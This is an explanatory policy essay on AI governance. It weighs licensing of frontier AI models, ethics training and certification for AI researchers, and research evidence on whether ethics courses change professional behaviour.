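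If training costs kept falling as fast as they did for image classifiers, a $1 billion training run would cost about $500 million in 15 months and $23 million in seven years. Criminals would need years to afford it, but a rich company or government abroad could pay for it now. Licensing might therefore usefully delay criminals but do little to slow a determined foreign competitor.

The argument that licensing is easy to evade conflicts with the fear that it would concentrate power. If anyone can get around a license, it can't give a few companies a monopoly on advanced AI. Still, both problems could occur in part if small law-abiding companies gave up while criminals and foreign laboratories carried on. Licensing would then protect the leading companies from some competitors without making the public much safer.

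The delay could be short because open-weight models, which anybody can download, are not far behind the best models. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind. A one-month review would use up a third of a three-month lead. With the same lead, a review as long as the FDA's typical 10 months would mean that a new American model came out seven months after an equally capable open-weight one. The real gap may be larger, since the leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

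A license to sell AI in the United States could cover foreign companies with American customers, but not a model available for download from a foreign website. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants to combine domestic rules with chip export controls and coordination with China, and he welcomes a new hotline for the American and Chinese governments to report incidents.

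The foreign-developer objection is much stronger against some reasons for licensing than others. If the aim is to keep hacking tools from criminals, a foreign model with the same abilities can defeat it. But if the aim is to prevent an accident inside the most advanced American laboratories, licensing can still help even if a less capable Chinese model exists, because American inspectors can reach those laboratories.

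### When each side is right

The case for licensing holds if the main danger comes from a few leading companies and officials concentrate on precautions they can check, such as secure test environments and protection against theft. The license would have to cover internal use, and officials would need to publish their criteria and set a deadline for decisions that is shorter than the time unlicensed models need to catch up. Under those conditions, the burden on small developers would be light, and even a few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used it to fix the flaws a new model had exposed.

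The critics are right if dangerous abilities soon become available in cheap models that thousands of people can train or adapt. A license would then restrict honest developers and miss many of the dangerous ones. The critics are also right if officials have to rely on vague judgments about safety, because the companies with the best lawyers and the closest ties to those officials would have the advantage.

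In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their advice is compatible with a narrow license, though they would not want it to take money and attention away from defenses that work no matter where a model comes from.

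## What would ethics training for AI researchers involve, and where is it required?

Reynolds quotes Bengio as saying that computer scientists don't usually get ethical training. That is too sweeping for computer science as a whole, but fairly accurate for the departments where AI companies probably do much of their recruiting.

The share of degrees that require ethics training depends on what counts as training. *‘Do I Have to Take This Class?’* (Weichert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed bachelor's degrees at 250 universities in 33 countries. A third required a separate course on computing ethics, and 46 percent didn't offer one. The review left out ethics taught inside technical courses. *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science* (Barkhuff and Zegura, 2026) counted both separate courses and ethics taught inside technical ones. In a random sample of 100 American programs,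 it found that 55 percent required some ethics. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 45 to 65 percent.

Weichert and colleagues found that higher-ranked American universities were less likely to offer a computing ethics course. Of the 26 in the world's top 100 for computer science, 14 offered none, compared with 5 of the 17 ranked between 100 and 200. Many AI researchers also have graduate degrees, which don't always require ethics training. Georgia Tech requires undergraduates in computing to study ethics, but not students in its master's program in computer science. Courses on AI often leave ethics out too. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, cites an earlier survey in which only 12 percent of technical machine-learning courses had any ethics content.

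ABET, the main American accreditor of computing degrees, requires that graduates be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles" (*Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs*, 2025). But accreditation is voluntary, and each university decides how to teach this. ABET has also drafted criteria for AI degrees that include "Ethics and responsible AI" as one of seven basic topics. CSAB (2026), the society that leads this work, expected final approval on November 6, 2026, and the criteria would take effect in fall 2027.

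The ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the AAAI recommend ethics training for every computer science student in their 2023 model curriculum, which universities don't have to follow. The hours table in the curriculum's *Body of Knowledge* gives "Society, Ethics, and the Profession" 18 of the 270 hours that every student should take, and gives AI 12. Each of the other 16 subject areas also includes an ethics unit, according to *Strategies for Operationalizing the CS2023 Society-Ethics-Profession Recommendations* (2024).

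### Four aims that proposals mix

An ethics course can teach researchers which rules apply to them, help them notice ethical problems, improve how they reason about those problems, or prepare them to act even when doing so is against their own interests. Proposals for ethics training rarely specify which of these goals the training should have, although each needs different lessons and a different kind of test.

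| Aim | What an AI researcher would study | How a teacher could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the rules | The company's safety framework, deadlines for reporting incidents, data protection law, whistleblower rights | A written exam |
| Noticing problems | Past accidents, and harmless-looking results that turned out to help attackers | Hand out an ordinary lab report and see who spots the danger without a hint |
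| Reasoning | How to weigh uncertain harms and benefits, and who would bear them | Have students defend a decision against the best objection to it |
| Acting under pressure | How to raise a concern, put it in writing and take it further | Role play, with a colleague as the impatient manager |

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Tuesday. The Thursday before, a researcher measuring how much the model costs to run happens to use 20 tasks from a hacking test. The model completes seven of them, up from one for the previous model.

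After a course on rules, she would know to check the company's safety framework, which might call for more tests above a certain score. She would also know that her finding probably isn't a reportable incident, since nothing has gone wrong yet, and that the company isn't allowed to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But if the framework doesn't cover this kind of test, she can't use the rules to decide what to do.

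She also has to realize that her finding matters. She could easily miss this, because her assignment was about costs and a jump from one to seven on a chart of test scores looks like good news. Training in noticing such results would have given her the habit of asking who else could use a new ability and whether the safety team had tried the model with the same tools.

Then she has to think it through. Seven out of 20 is unlikely to be luck when the previous model managed one, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company. Releasing the model might help criminals. Waiting would cost the company sales and delay customers who would use the model to find flaws in their own software. A researcher trained in reasoning would look for options in between, such as two more days of testing or early access for security firms only. She would also consider which mistake is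 easier to repair, which is usually a week's delay rather than a harmful release.

By Friday the researcher thinks the company should run more tests. Her manager replies that the safety team has signed off, that competitors' models can do the same, and that the launch can't be delayed. Many ethics courses stop before this point, but Giving Voice to Values, a method Mary Gentile developed for business schools, starts here. Students assume they already know what is right, and rehearse what to say, to whom, and how to answer the likely excuses. The researcher might practice asking for one specific thing, such as a two-day test, in an email that records the result. She would also learn who can overrule her manager, and how far the law protects her if she has to report her concerns outside the company. The whistleblower section of California's frontier AI law covers employees whose job is to assess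 or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone whose job is to measure running costs may have to rely on general employment law.

Universities seem to neglect this last aim. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for jobs, checked the degree requirements at universities that several of its respondents attended. Of these, 56 percent required a separate ethics course, and all but one of the rest had compulsory ethics modules. The study still concluded that the curricula didn't appear to prepare students for ethical decisions in their careers, including whom to work for.

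### Courses that already exist

Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, which began in 2017, puts philosophers into computer science courses. A philosopher, often a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, works with the course's instructor to find an ethical question in the technical material, then teaches a session on it. In a machine-learning course, students who have just trained a model to rank job applicants might discuss how it could discriminate against women even if its data didn't include the applicants' sex. By 2023, the program had placed modules in every major area of undergraduate computer science except the theory of computing, according to Dougherty's count.

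This format suits teaching students to notice ethical questions and reason about them, because they meet each question alongside the technical choice that raises it. But a student who took six courses with one 75-minute session each would get only seven and a half hours over a whole degree. In *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education* (Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2024), most of the 318 American computing educators surveyed wanted a separate course as well as embedded sessions, with teachers from several disciplines.

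US research funders have their own requirements, which come with grants. The table compares them with Harvard's program.

| Training | Who must attend | Hours | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded EthiCS | Students in a course that includes a module | Usually one class session per course | A philosopher teaches within the technical course |
| RCR training, National Science Foundation (NSF) | Students, postdoctoral researchers, faculty and other senior staff on NSF grants | No minimum | The university decides, and often uses online modules |
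| RCR training, National Institutes of Health (NIH) | People on NIH training, fellowship and career development awards | Generally at least eight, at each career stage and at least every four years | Mostly live discussion, since online modules alone aren't enough |
| Human-subjects training, NIH | Key staff on NIH-funded research that involves people | No minimum | The university decides, and usually chooses an online course with quizzes |

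In 2007, Congress ordered the NSF to require training in the responsible conduct of research (RCR). The agency has applied the requirement to students and postdoctoral researchers since 2010 and to faculty since 2023. An American doctoral student in AI who is paid from an NSF grant should have had some ethics training, which is another exception to Bengio's claim. But RCR courses are mostly about honest research. They cover invented data, plagiarism, credit for authors, conflicts of interest and the treatment of junior colleagues. The NIH's list of RCR topics includes the scientist's responsibilities to society, but a student could finish many RCR courses without discussing whether to publish a dangerous result.

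Training for research on human subjects covers consent, privacy, and whether the risks to participants are reasonable. A team that used NIH money to test how well a chatbot persuades volunteers would need it. A team that trained a model on public web pages usually wouldn't, because that normally doesn't count as research on human subjects. When ethics boards weigh a study's risks, the federal rules behind this training tell them to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying its findings, which are what worry Bengio most about AI.

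None of these requirements covers a company that pays for its own research, as the leading AI developers mostly do.

### Do any laws require it for AI developers?

China comes closest to requiring ethics training for AI researchers. Its general ethics review measures, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), date from September 2023 and apply to companies as well as universities. An organization whose work in AI, medicine or the life sciences touches ethically sensitive areas must set up an ethics committee, whose duties include training the organization's researchers in ethics. The measures don't set hours or a syllabus for the training. Their penalties are aimed at people who start research without a required review or get approval by deceit, so skipping the training carries little direct risk.

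Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that ten government departments issued further measures in April 2026, this time for AI alone. An unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) shows that these keep the committees' existing duties, which include training. A separate article of the measures includes a promise to support ethics courses but doesn't require anyone to attend them. Reviewers must also check whether the qualifications of a project's technical staff meet "relevant requirements." The article containing this rule doesn't specify those requirements, but a committee might use it to ask for proof of ethics training.

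The review gives the Chinese system more force than the training clause does. A committee can reject a project, normally within 30 days, and can suspend one it has already approved. Organizations without a committee can hire an outside service center, which may also sell training. The measures forbid a center from carrying out both the first review and the re-examination of the same project, but the articles on service centers don't stop one from training a company's researchers and then reviewing their work. This could make the center reluctant to reject a good customer's project. The system is still new, and Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) describes a trial that began in selected regions in May.

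The EU's AI Act has a training duty that applies to AI developers but hardly covers their research. Article 4 concerns "AI literacy", the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. From February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The amendments of July 2026 weakened this duty. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level, according to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The law requires no set format or certificate. The regulator suggests three stages, from the basics of AI to training for particular roles, which can focus on ethics.

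Article 4 covers people who deal with the "operation and use" of AI systems. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Act still exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. An engineer at an AI company may therefore need training to use the company's chatbot at work, but not to develop the next version.

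Enforcement is light too. National authorities were due to start supervising the duty on August 3, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* (2025). But Cabral (2025), a legal analysis from before the amendments, says the Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4 alone. Bundesnetzagentur warns, however, that poor AI literacy can count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if somebody is harmed, and advises companies to keep records of their training.

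UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, is the most direct about who needs training. It asks governments to ensure that "AI researchers are trained in research ethics" and to make researchers consider ethics in their designs and publications. The recommendation doesn't bind states as a treaty would, places no duty on developers, and doesn't specify how many hours of training researchers need. Governments only have to report on their progress. The United States wasn't a member when UNESCO adopted the recommendation, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

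### What AI companies teach their own staff

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published detailed safety frameworks, but none appears to have published a syllabus, number of hours or completion rate for ethics training of its researchers since 2025. They may well provide such training without announcing it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. Its examples of a healthy attitude to risk include surveying staff anonymously on whether they understand the company's safety framework and know how to raise concerns, and reminding them of the whistleblower policy every year. These measures deal with rules and with acting under pressure. The code doesn't oblige companies to publish the survey results.

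Microsoft was more open. In its 2024 report on responsible AI, it said that 99 percent of employees had completed the previous year's compulsory conduct training, which included a section on AI. That figure shows only attendance, and a short module for a whole workforce is unlikely to prepare a researcher for a conversation like the one on Friday. A government that wanted to know more could ask on a registration form what the company teaches and to whom.

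### Who would set the syllabus?

If the companies wrote the course, they could teach researchers to trust internal procedures and not raise concerns outside them. Universities and professional societies are more independent, but they have little power over people who have already graduated. Governments can make a course compulsory, but a new government can change the course's content.

Standards for ethics teaching shift with politics. In its 2023–24 criteria, quoted by Weichert and colleagues, ABET expected graduates to take account of "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility principles" as well as legal and ethical ones. The 2026–27 criteria omit those words. ABET is also still defining "professional responsibilities", and a notice from CSAB (2026) schedules the decision for fall 2027. In China, AI ethics includes the state's interests. According to the summary in CSET's *(Trial)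 Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), the draft rules required ethics committees to confirm that a technology didn't "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

One objection to a compulsory course is that it would impose one contested morality on everyone. AI researchers disagree, often for good reasons, about military work, about publishing model weights, and about how much weight to give to a small chance of catastrophe. Researchers who had to say they agreed with the official answer to keep their jobs would have a fair complaint, and a stronger one if the course led to a certificate required by law.

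The usual reply is that most of the syllabus needn't take sides. People can agree that a researcher shouldn't hide a test result, and should know how to report one, without settling a debate in moral philosophy. On disputed questions, teachers can have students argue both sides and grade the argument instead of the conclusion. This reply works well for rules, reasoning and acting, but less well for noticing problems, because somebody has to choose which problems students learn to see. A course about biased hiring software and a course about AI that escapes control would teach students to look for different dangers. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* found that the issues students worried about most matched the usual topics of ethics syllabuses, though this doesn't prove that the courses caused the worry. A law could limit the problem by requiring public syllabuses and accepting several competing courses,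 so that no single body chose the examples for the whole industry.

Some critics think individual morality is the wrong subject for these courses. In a 2021 review of AI ethics syllabi, summarized by Weichert and colleagues, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues argued that such courses encourage engineers to see themselves as a "solitary saviour". They wanted the courses to include more law and policy, and to give more attention to institutions and to people outside computing. In the case above, that would mean teaching both the researcher and her manager that she shouldn't have to decide alone whether the model is safe to release.

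## Does ethics training change what researchers do?

Ethics courses can improve people's knowledge of ethical questions and their confidence in dealing with them. Their effect on what people do at work is much less certain, because few studies have measured conduct, and those that did found mixed results. The best evidence of changed behavior comes from a class on the ethics of eating meat, where students did not face workplace pressures such as having to defy a manager or delay a product.

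### What could a study measure?

In the earlier example, a researcher discovered five days before a release that her company's new model had become much better at hacking. Someone who wanted to know whether an ethics course had helped her could measure four things:

- what she knows, with an exam on the company's rules
- how she reasons, with a written dilemma (in the widely used Defining Issues Test, people rate and rank the considerations that matter in a moral problem)
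- what she says she would do, with a questionnaire
- what she actually does when she finds such a result.

The researcher could do well on the exam, the dilemma and the questionnaire and still keep quiet. She knows the exam is about ethics, but nothing on her chart of running costs is labeled "ethics". The written dilemma gives her the relevant facts and time to think. She risks nothing by giving a good answer on the questionnaire, but she could lose her manager's goodwill by speaking up on Friday.

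In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer cite research in which professional ethicists behaved no better than people of similar social background on a wide variety of measures. Philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but they report eating it about as often.

Conduct is also the hardest of the four to observe, because people hide misconduct and a company can count only the concerns its staff raise. Most evaluators therefore measure something easier. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that a large 2017 review of ethics teaching in the sciences, by Logan Watts and colleagues, didn't use behavior as a test of success. Almost every study available for the review had measured reasoning, attitudes or knowledge of standards.

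### What reviews of ethics courses found

In a 2009 meta-analysis, Alison Antes and colleagues combined the results of 26 evaluations of ethics programs for scientists and found a modest benefit overall. Programs did better when they used cases, had participants interact, and let them practice realistic decisions. Separate seminars also did better than ethics sessions inside existing courses.

That last result counts against embedded programs like Harvard's, but not decisively, because nobody randomly assigned universities to a format. The separate seminars may have had more hours or more motivated students. Still, the result suggests that universities have adopted the embedded format for reasons other than proof that it works better.

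The findings from business are weaker. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) found that courses had a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behavior or awareness. A later review, *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, was more encouraging about focused workshops for professionals, which are closer to what an AI company might run. It also found considerable problems with many of the evaluation measures, so some of the apparent success may come from easy tests.

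Many evaluations have no control group. Suppose that a class scores 60 on an ethics test before a course and 66 afterward. The course may have raised the score, but so may familiarity with the test or a scandal in the news that month. Separating these explanations requires a comparison with a similar class that didn't take the course, and only random assignment makes it likely that the classes are similar. *Effectiveness of medical ethics education* (Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) included 26 studies, of which only five described random assignment. This is a poor record for medicine, which has taught ethics for far longer than computer science has.

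Reviewers can't fix flaws in these studies afterward, especially when the published reports omit essential details of the methods. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* describes this problem and calls the effects of ethics training across science, engineering and business "modest at best", though it notes that recent reviews report improvement.

### Do computing students learn anything from it?

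Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto ran one of the larger evaluations of embedded ethics in the winter of 2021. According to a reader's summary of their paper, *Notes on: 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses: Does it Work?'*, 217 students took two ethics modules on contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each student argued for an assigned point of view, such as that of a health professional or of someone who cared most about privacy. A comparison group of 624 students in a different programming course took no modules.

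All the students answered six questions, each scored out of seven, about their interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them. The average total, out of 42, rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among students who had the modules and from 27.9 to 28.2 among the others, an extra gain of about two thirds of a point per question. At the end, the groups were about 0.6 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student with the modules finished ahead of about 73 percent of the students without them, compared with 50 percent if the modules had no effect.

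This is a respectable result for two class sessions, and the large comparison group makes it better evidence than most. But the students weren't randomly assigned, and the groups differed in other ways, including the share of women (38 percent of the comparison group and 24 percent of the group with modules). The survey also measured interest and confidence, and a researcher who is too confident in her ability to handle an ethical problem may be less likely to ask for help.

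Other evaluations of computing courses have similar limits. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from Northeastern University's program but says that the popularity of such modules has outpaced the evidence for them. *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2023) again measured attitudes and confidence, and called for more research on whether embedded programs work as a whole. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) asked students in three computing courses how capable they felt on ethics topics and whether the material belonged in the curriculum. These measures can't show whether a graduate would report a dangerous test result five years later.

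### Does a code of ethics change developers' decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) came closer to measuring conduct by asking people what they would do. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. They imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer, and in each of 11 situations they chose one of two actions or answered "unsure". The researchers randomly chose about half of them to see the code of ethics of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. The rest learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

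The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. One decision was modeled on the Volkswagen scandal, and the table shows how many people said they would write software to cheat a test.

| | Saw the ACM code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) |
| Professionals | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |

The professionals' answers are alarming with or without the code. Of the 105, 100 said that ethical behavior was definitely or probably important for success in an organization, and 42 said they would build the cheating software, so at least 37 said both. A survey of their attitudes alone would have made them look ethical.

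The experiment is weaker evidence against ethics training than it seems. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the study compared a detailed code with a general reminder. Reading a code for a few minutes is also much less than taking a course. Each group had only about 50 professionals, so even a change from 40 to 50 percent would probably have gone undetected.

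Another result from the same study suggests that knowing about a real case might help. None of the 19 students who afterward mentioned recognizing the Volkswagen story had agreed to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may be more cautious for other reasons, so this doesn't prove that knowing the story changed anyone's mind. Still, it fits the finding that courses built on cases do better, and a course for AI researchers could easily use the incidents of 2026 as cases.

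### Scientists' own reports of misconduct

In *What do mentoring and training in the responsible conduct of research have…* (2007), Melissa Anderson of the University of Minnesota and colleagues compared scientists who had been trained in the responsible conduct of research with those who hadn't. They used a 2002 survey of scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health. In all, 1,479 early-career and 1,768 mid-career scientists answered, response rates of 43 and 52 percent. The survey asked about eight kinds of questionable behavior, from mishandling data to misusing funds.

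Early-career scientists with ethics training were more likely to admit to problems with data. Mid-career scientists who had ethics training both in separate courses and within other teaching were less likely to admit to breaking policies, misusing funds or cutting corners. Mentoring was more clearly linked to behavior. Early-career scientists whose mentors had discussed ethics and research with them reported less misbehavior, while those whose mentors had advised them on funding and professional survival reported more.

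LabOnline's *Lecturing on ethics leads to misconduct* (2007) states a causal conclusion that the survey can't support. A course can teach people to recognize misconduct in behavior they had considered normal, and they would then admit to more of it without having done more. Departments with a history of misconduct might also train their staff more. The result could also be due to chance, because eight kinds of behavior in two groups of scientists give 16 comparisons for each type of training. At the usual significance level, we would expect nearly one of those to look significant even if training had no effect. The worst offenders were also probably the least likely to respond or to answer truthfully.

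An experiment avoids some of these problems. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an intervention meant to make researchers more reluctant to use such practices. It didn't have the intended effect, and if anything it tended to make people rationalize the practices. The paper also cites earlier work in which research ethics training left trainees overconfident about handling problems and too sure of their own ethics. Neither finding shows that training usually backfires, but a company that introduces a course should allow for the possibility that it will do harm.

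### The class that changed what students bought

The strongest evidence that an ethics class can change behavior comes from a 2020 study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues. They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat from factory farms, and the other read an argument for giving to charity. Both groups could watch a short video and then had a 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained receipts for 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students made on campus.

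Before the class, 52 percent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterward, the figure fell to 45 percent among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52 percent among the others. Those students gave up about one in eight of their usual meat purchases, and the fall seems to have lasted at least several weeks. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, so the change came from many students each eating slightly less meat.

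Cokelet and Singer expected the class to reduce meat purchases, while their collaborator Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change. His 2013 review, also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, had found no overall effect on behavior in the very limited data then available, which came from two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of student donations.

The study still has weaknesses. Assignment to the groups was only partly random, and all the teaching assistants who taught about meat were vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic. In a separate test, students received a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant. Only a third of them used it, and of those, 10 percent bought something vegetarian or vegan, whichever class they had taken. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the result is a reason for caution.

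Students' stated plans were a poor predictor of what they bought. The correlation between planning to avoid factory-farmed meat and buying meat was −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship, so plans accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in purchases. An evaluator who relies on a questionnaire at the end of an AI ethics course could seriously misjudge the course's effect.

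The charity class may even have backfired. Students who had read that it is wrong to buy luxuries instead of donating the money showed less intention of avoiding luxury spending than students in the class on meat.

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, ran a similar study with 730 students in three more classes, and a separate team also found a fall in meat purchases. *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication* cites the two studies by Schwitzgebel's team as a reason to think that teaching could also strengthen people's attachment to truth. It calls both studies randomized controlled trials, though the first doesn't fully meet that standard. Extending the findings to other virtues is also a leap. A student in a cafeteria can act on the lesson at every meal, knows exactly what it requires, and gives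 up almost nothing by following it. An AI researcher may face a serious decision about safety only once in several years, with incomplete evidence and a manager waiting for an answer.

### Is the problem ignorance or pressure?

Some critics of ethics training think it addresses the wrong cause. They say people cut corners because of deadlines, competition and what their managers reward, and that most already know better. The Volkswagen case supports this view. McNamara and colleagues note that engineers raised their objections to the cheating software with management instead of the authorities. These engineers had already noticed the problem and reasoned about it correctly, so a course in those skills would have taught them little.

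Anderson told LabOnline that "a sense of competition increases misbehaviour" and that cooperation reduces it. Leading AI companies compete intensely, and employees who own shares may lose money if a competitor releases first. If Anderson is right, an hour of ethics teaching has to outweigh the competitive pressure researchers feel every working day.

However, the evidence for this explanation has the same weaknesses as the evidence against training. Anderson's findings about competition also rely on scientists' self-reports, and people who have misbehaved may blame the pressure they were under. A critic can't reasonably dismiss the survey's findings on courses but accept those on competition. Pressure also can't explain every failure. The researcher in the example might overlook her hacking result even without a deadline, and paying her differently wouldn't help her see it.

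Interviews with researchers suggest that the two explanations overlap. In *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)*, interviewees described researchers who didn't know good practice and supervisors who had no time to teach it. One interviewee complained that funders kept adding "tick boxes" without adding training or capacity. A company could easily make the same mistake by making staff click through an online ethics module during the week of a launch.

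### Training the managers as well

Supporters of training can accept much of this criticism and reply that courses and organizational change depend on each other. A company might promise to protect employees who raise concerns, but employees also have to know whom to tell and what to write down, which a course can teach them. The course is of little use, though, if managers ignore the concerns employees report.

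This reply implies that companies should train the people who set the deadlines. In the focus groups described in *Stakeholders' perspectives on research integrity training practices*, everyone considered supervisors crucial, and participants wanted training to include them. One researcher explained that junior staff see what a supervisor does and ask why they shouldn't do it too. Anderson similarly found that what mentors talked about was associated with how junior scientists behaved. Yet *Towards a Research Agenda for Promoting Responsible Research Practices* says that hardly any programs on responsible research are aimed at senior researchers.

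For Tuesday's release, a company could require a written answer to any safety concern before launch and name someone outside the product team who can delay the launch. The manager would then have to give reasons for refusing two more days of tests. Training would still be useful, because the rule has no effect until somebody notices the result and raises a concern. The theory is sensible, but focus groups can't show that combining training with such a rule works.

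### How much could it change decisions about AI safety?

Suppose that 40 of every 100 researchers who come across a worrying result would report it without training. If a course changed the behavior of one in eight of the other 60, as the meat class did with purchases, about 47 would report it. This estimate is rough and optimistic, but seven more reports per 100 worrying results would be worth the price of a short course.

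The gain could matter more if several people see the same result, because one report may be enough. If three people decided independently, the chance that at least one speaks up would rise from 78 to about 85 percent. But they would probably share a manager and a deadline, so they might all stay silent for the same reason.

The true effect is likely to be smaller than in the cafeteria, since speaking up is harder than choosing a different lunch. A reasonable estimate is between no change and those seven extra reports. Training is most likely to help with easy steps that researchers can take without anyone's permission, such as rerunning a test, recording a result or asking the safety team a question. It is much less likely to affect whether a company launches a model, because executives decide that. Training also can't replace technical precautions such as a sealed test network, which works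 whether or not anyone speaks up.

### A trial that would settle it

A good trial would record what researchers do on tasks they haven't been told are tests. Several AI companies could take part, and the organizers would randomly assign whole teams, because colleagues who sit together would share what they had learned. Half the teams would take a case-based ethics course with their managers. The other half would spend the same number of hours on an unrelated course, as the charity group did in Riverside. A second random assignment would place half of each group under the rule that managers must answer safety concerns in writing before a release, so a quarter of the teams would get both measures and a quarter would get neither.

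Over the following year, the organizers would occasionally plant a realistic fake warning sign in a team's ordinary work, such as an unexpected jump in a model's hacking score. They would record whether anyone reported it within a week and what the manager did next. They would also plant harmless oddities to check whether the course had made people report everything, which would overwhelm the safety team with false alarms. A safety officer outside the teams would know which results were fake, so that no real release depended on a fake result.

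Researchers would have to agree beforehand to receive planted results at some point, much as employees accept that their company may send them fake phishing emails. Agreeing would make them somewhat more alert, but equally in every group. The companies couldn't discipline anyone for how they handled the planted results, because that would give researchers a reason to treat the exercise as an exam.

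The trial would need nearly 400 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in reporting from 40 to 50 percent, if everyone acted independently. Because teammates influence each other, it might need about 1,200 people altogether. Testing whether the course and the rule work better together than separately would take several times as many people, or repeated planted results for each team. Detecting the seven-point gain in the optimistic estimate would take about twice as many people as detecting a ten-point gain.

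Ethics training for working researchers can be tested in randomized trials. *Building research capacity in Botswana* (Barchi, Kasimatis-Singleton and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2010 trial in which university faculty and members of research ethics committees attended two seminars and took one of two randomly assigned online programs. The trial examined how well they could apply ethical reasoning to research. A trial with AI researchers would go further by following participants after they returned to work.

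The companies and the organizers should publish the full plan before the trial begins and commit to releasing the results whatever they are. If the written-answer rule increased reporting and the course didn't, a company could drop the course and keep the rule. If the course helped people notice warning signs but managers kept overruling them, the next step would be to change who can delay a release.

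## Should the people who build AI be individually certified?

Certifying every AI researcher would probably fail, but certifying the few people who approve dangerous steps could help if the law also required their signature. An ethics course gives the researcher who found the hacking result a better argument but no more authority. A certificate adds an exam she can fail, a code of conduct she has to follow, and a body that can revoke the certificate. Revoking it would have little effect if the work didn't legally require one, because her company could go on employing her as before.

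### What a doctor or an engineer can refuse

American doctors must pass national examinations and hold a state license, which a medical board can suspend. A hospital can't overrule the board, so its doctors answer to somebody besides their employer.

Engineers who want the title of Professional Engineer go through a similar process. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) describes the standard route as an accredited degree, an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals of engineering, four years of experience, a second exam, and recommendations from engineers who already hold the license. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers puts public safety first. It requires engineers to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if somebody overrules them in a way that endangers life or property.

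A duty like this can give an employee a legal reason to refuse an order. In 1975 Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, refused to keep working on a diarrhea medicine for children because it contained a lot of saccharin, which some scientists suspected of causing cancer. Ortho moved her to other work, and she resigned and sued. The New Jersey Supreme Court said in 1980 that a professional's code of ethics may oblige her to refuse an employer's order, and that an employee fired for refusing can sue if the code expresses a clear public policy. But Pierce lost, because the court found the Hippocratic oath too general to settle the matter and doctors could reasonably disagree about the danger of saccharin.

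A code that told AI researchers to avoid harm would probably fail the same test. A rule against testing hacking agents on a network with a route to the internet would be more likely to pass, because a judge could tell whether the employer had ordered someone to break it.

Refusing also achieves little if the employer can ask someone else. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, Allan McDonald, who represented the maker of the booster rockets at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A vice president in Utah signed it instead, and seven astronauts died the next day.

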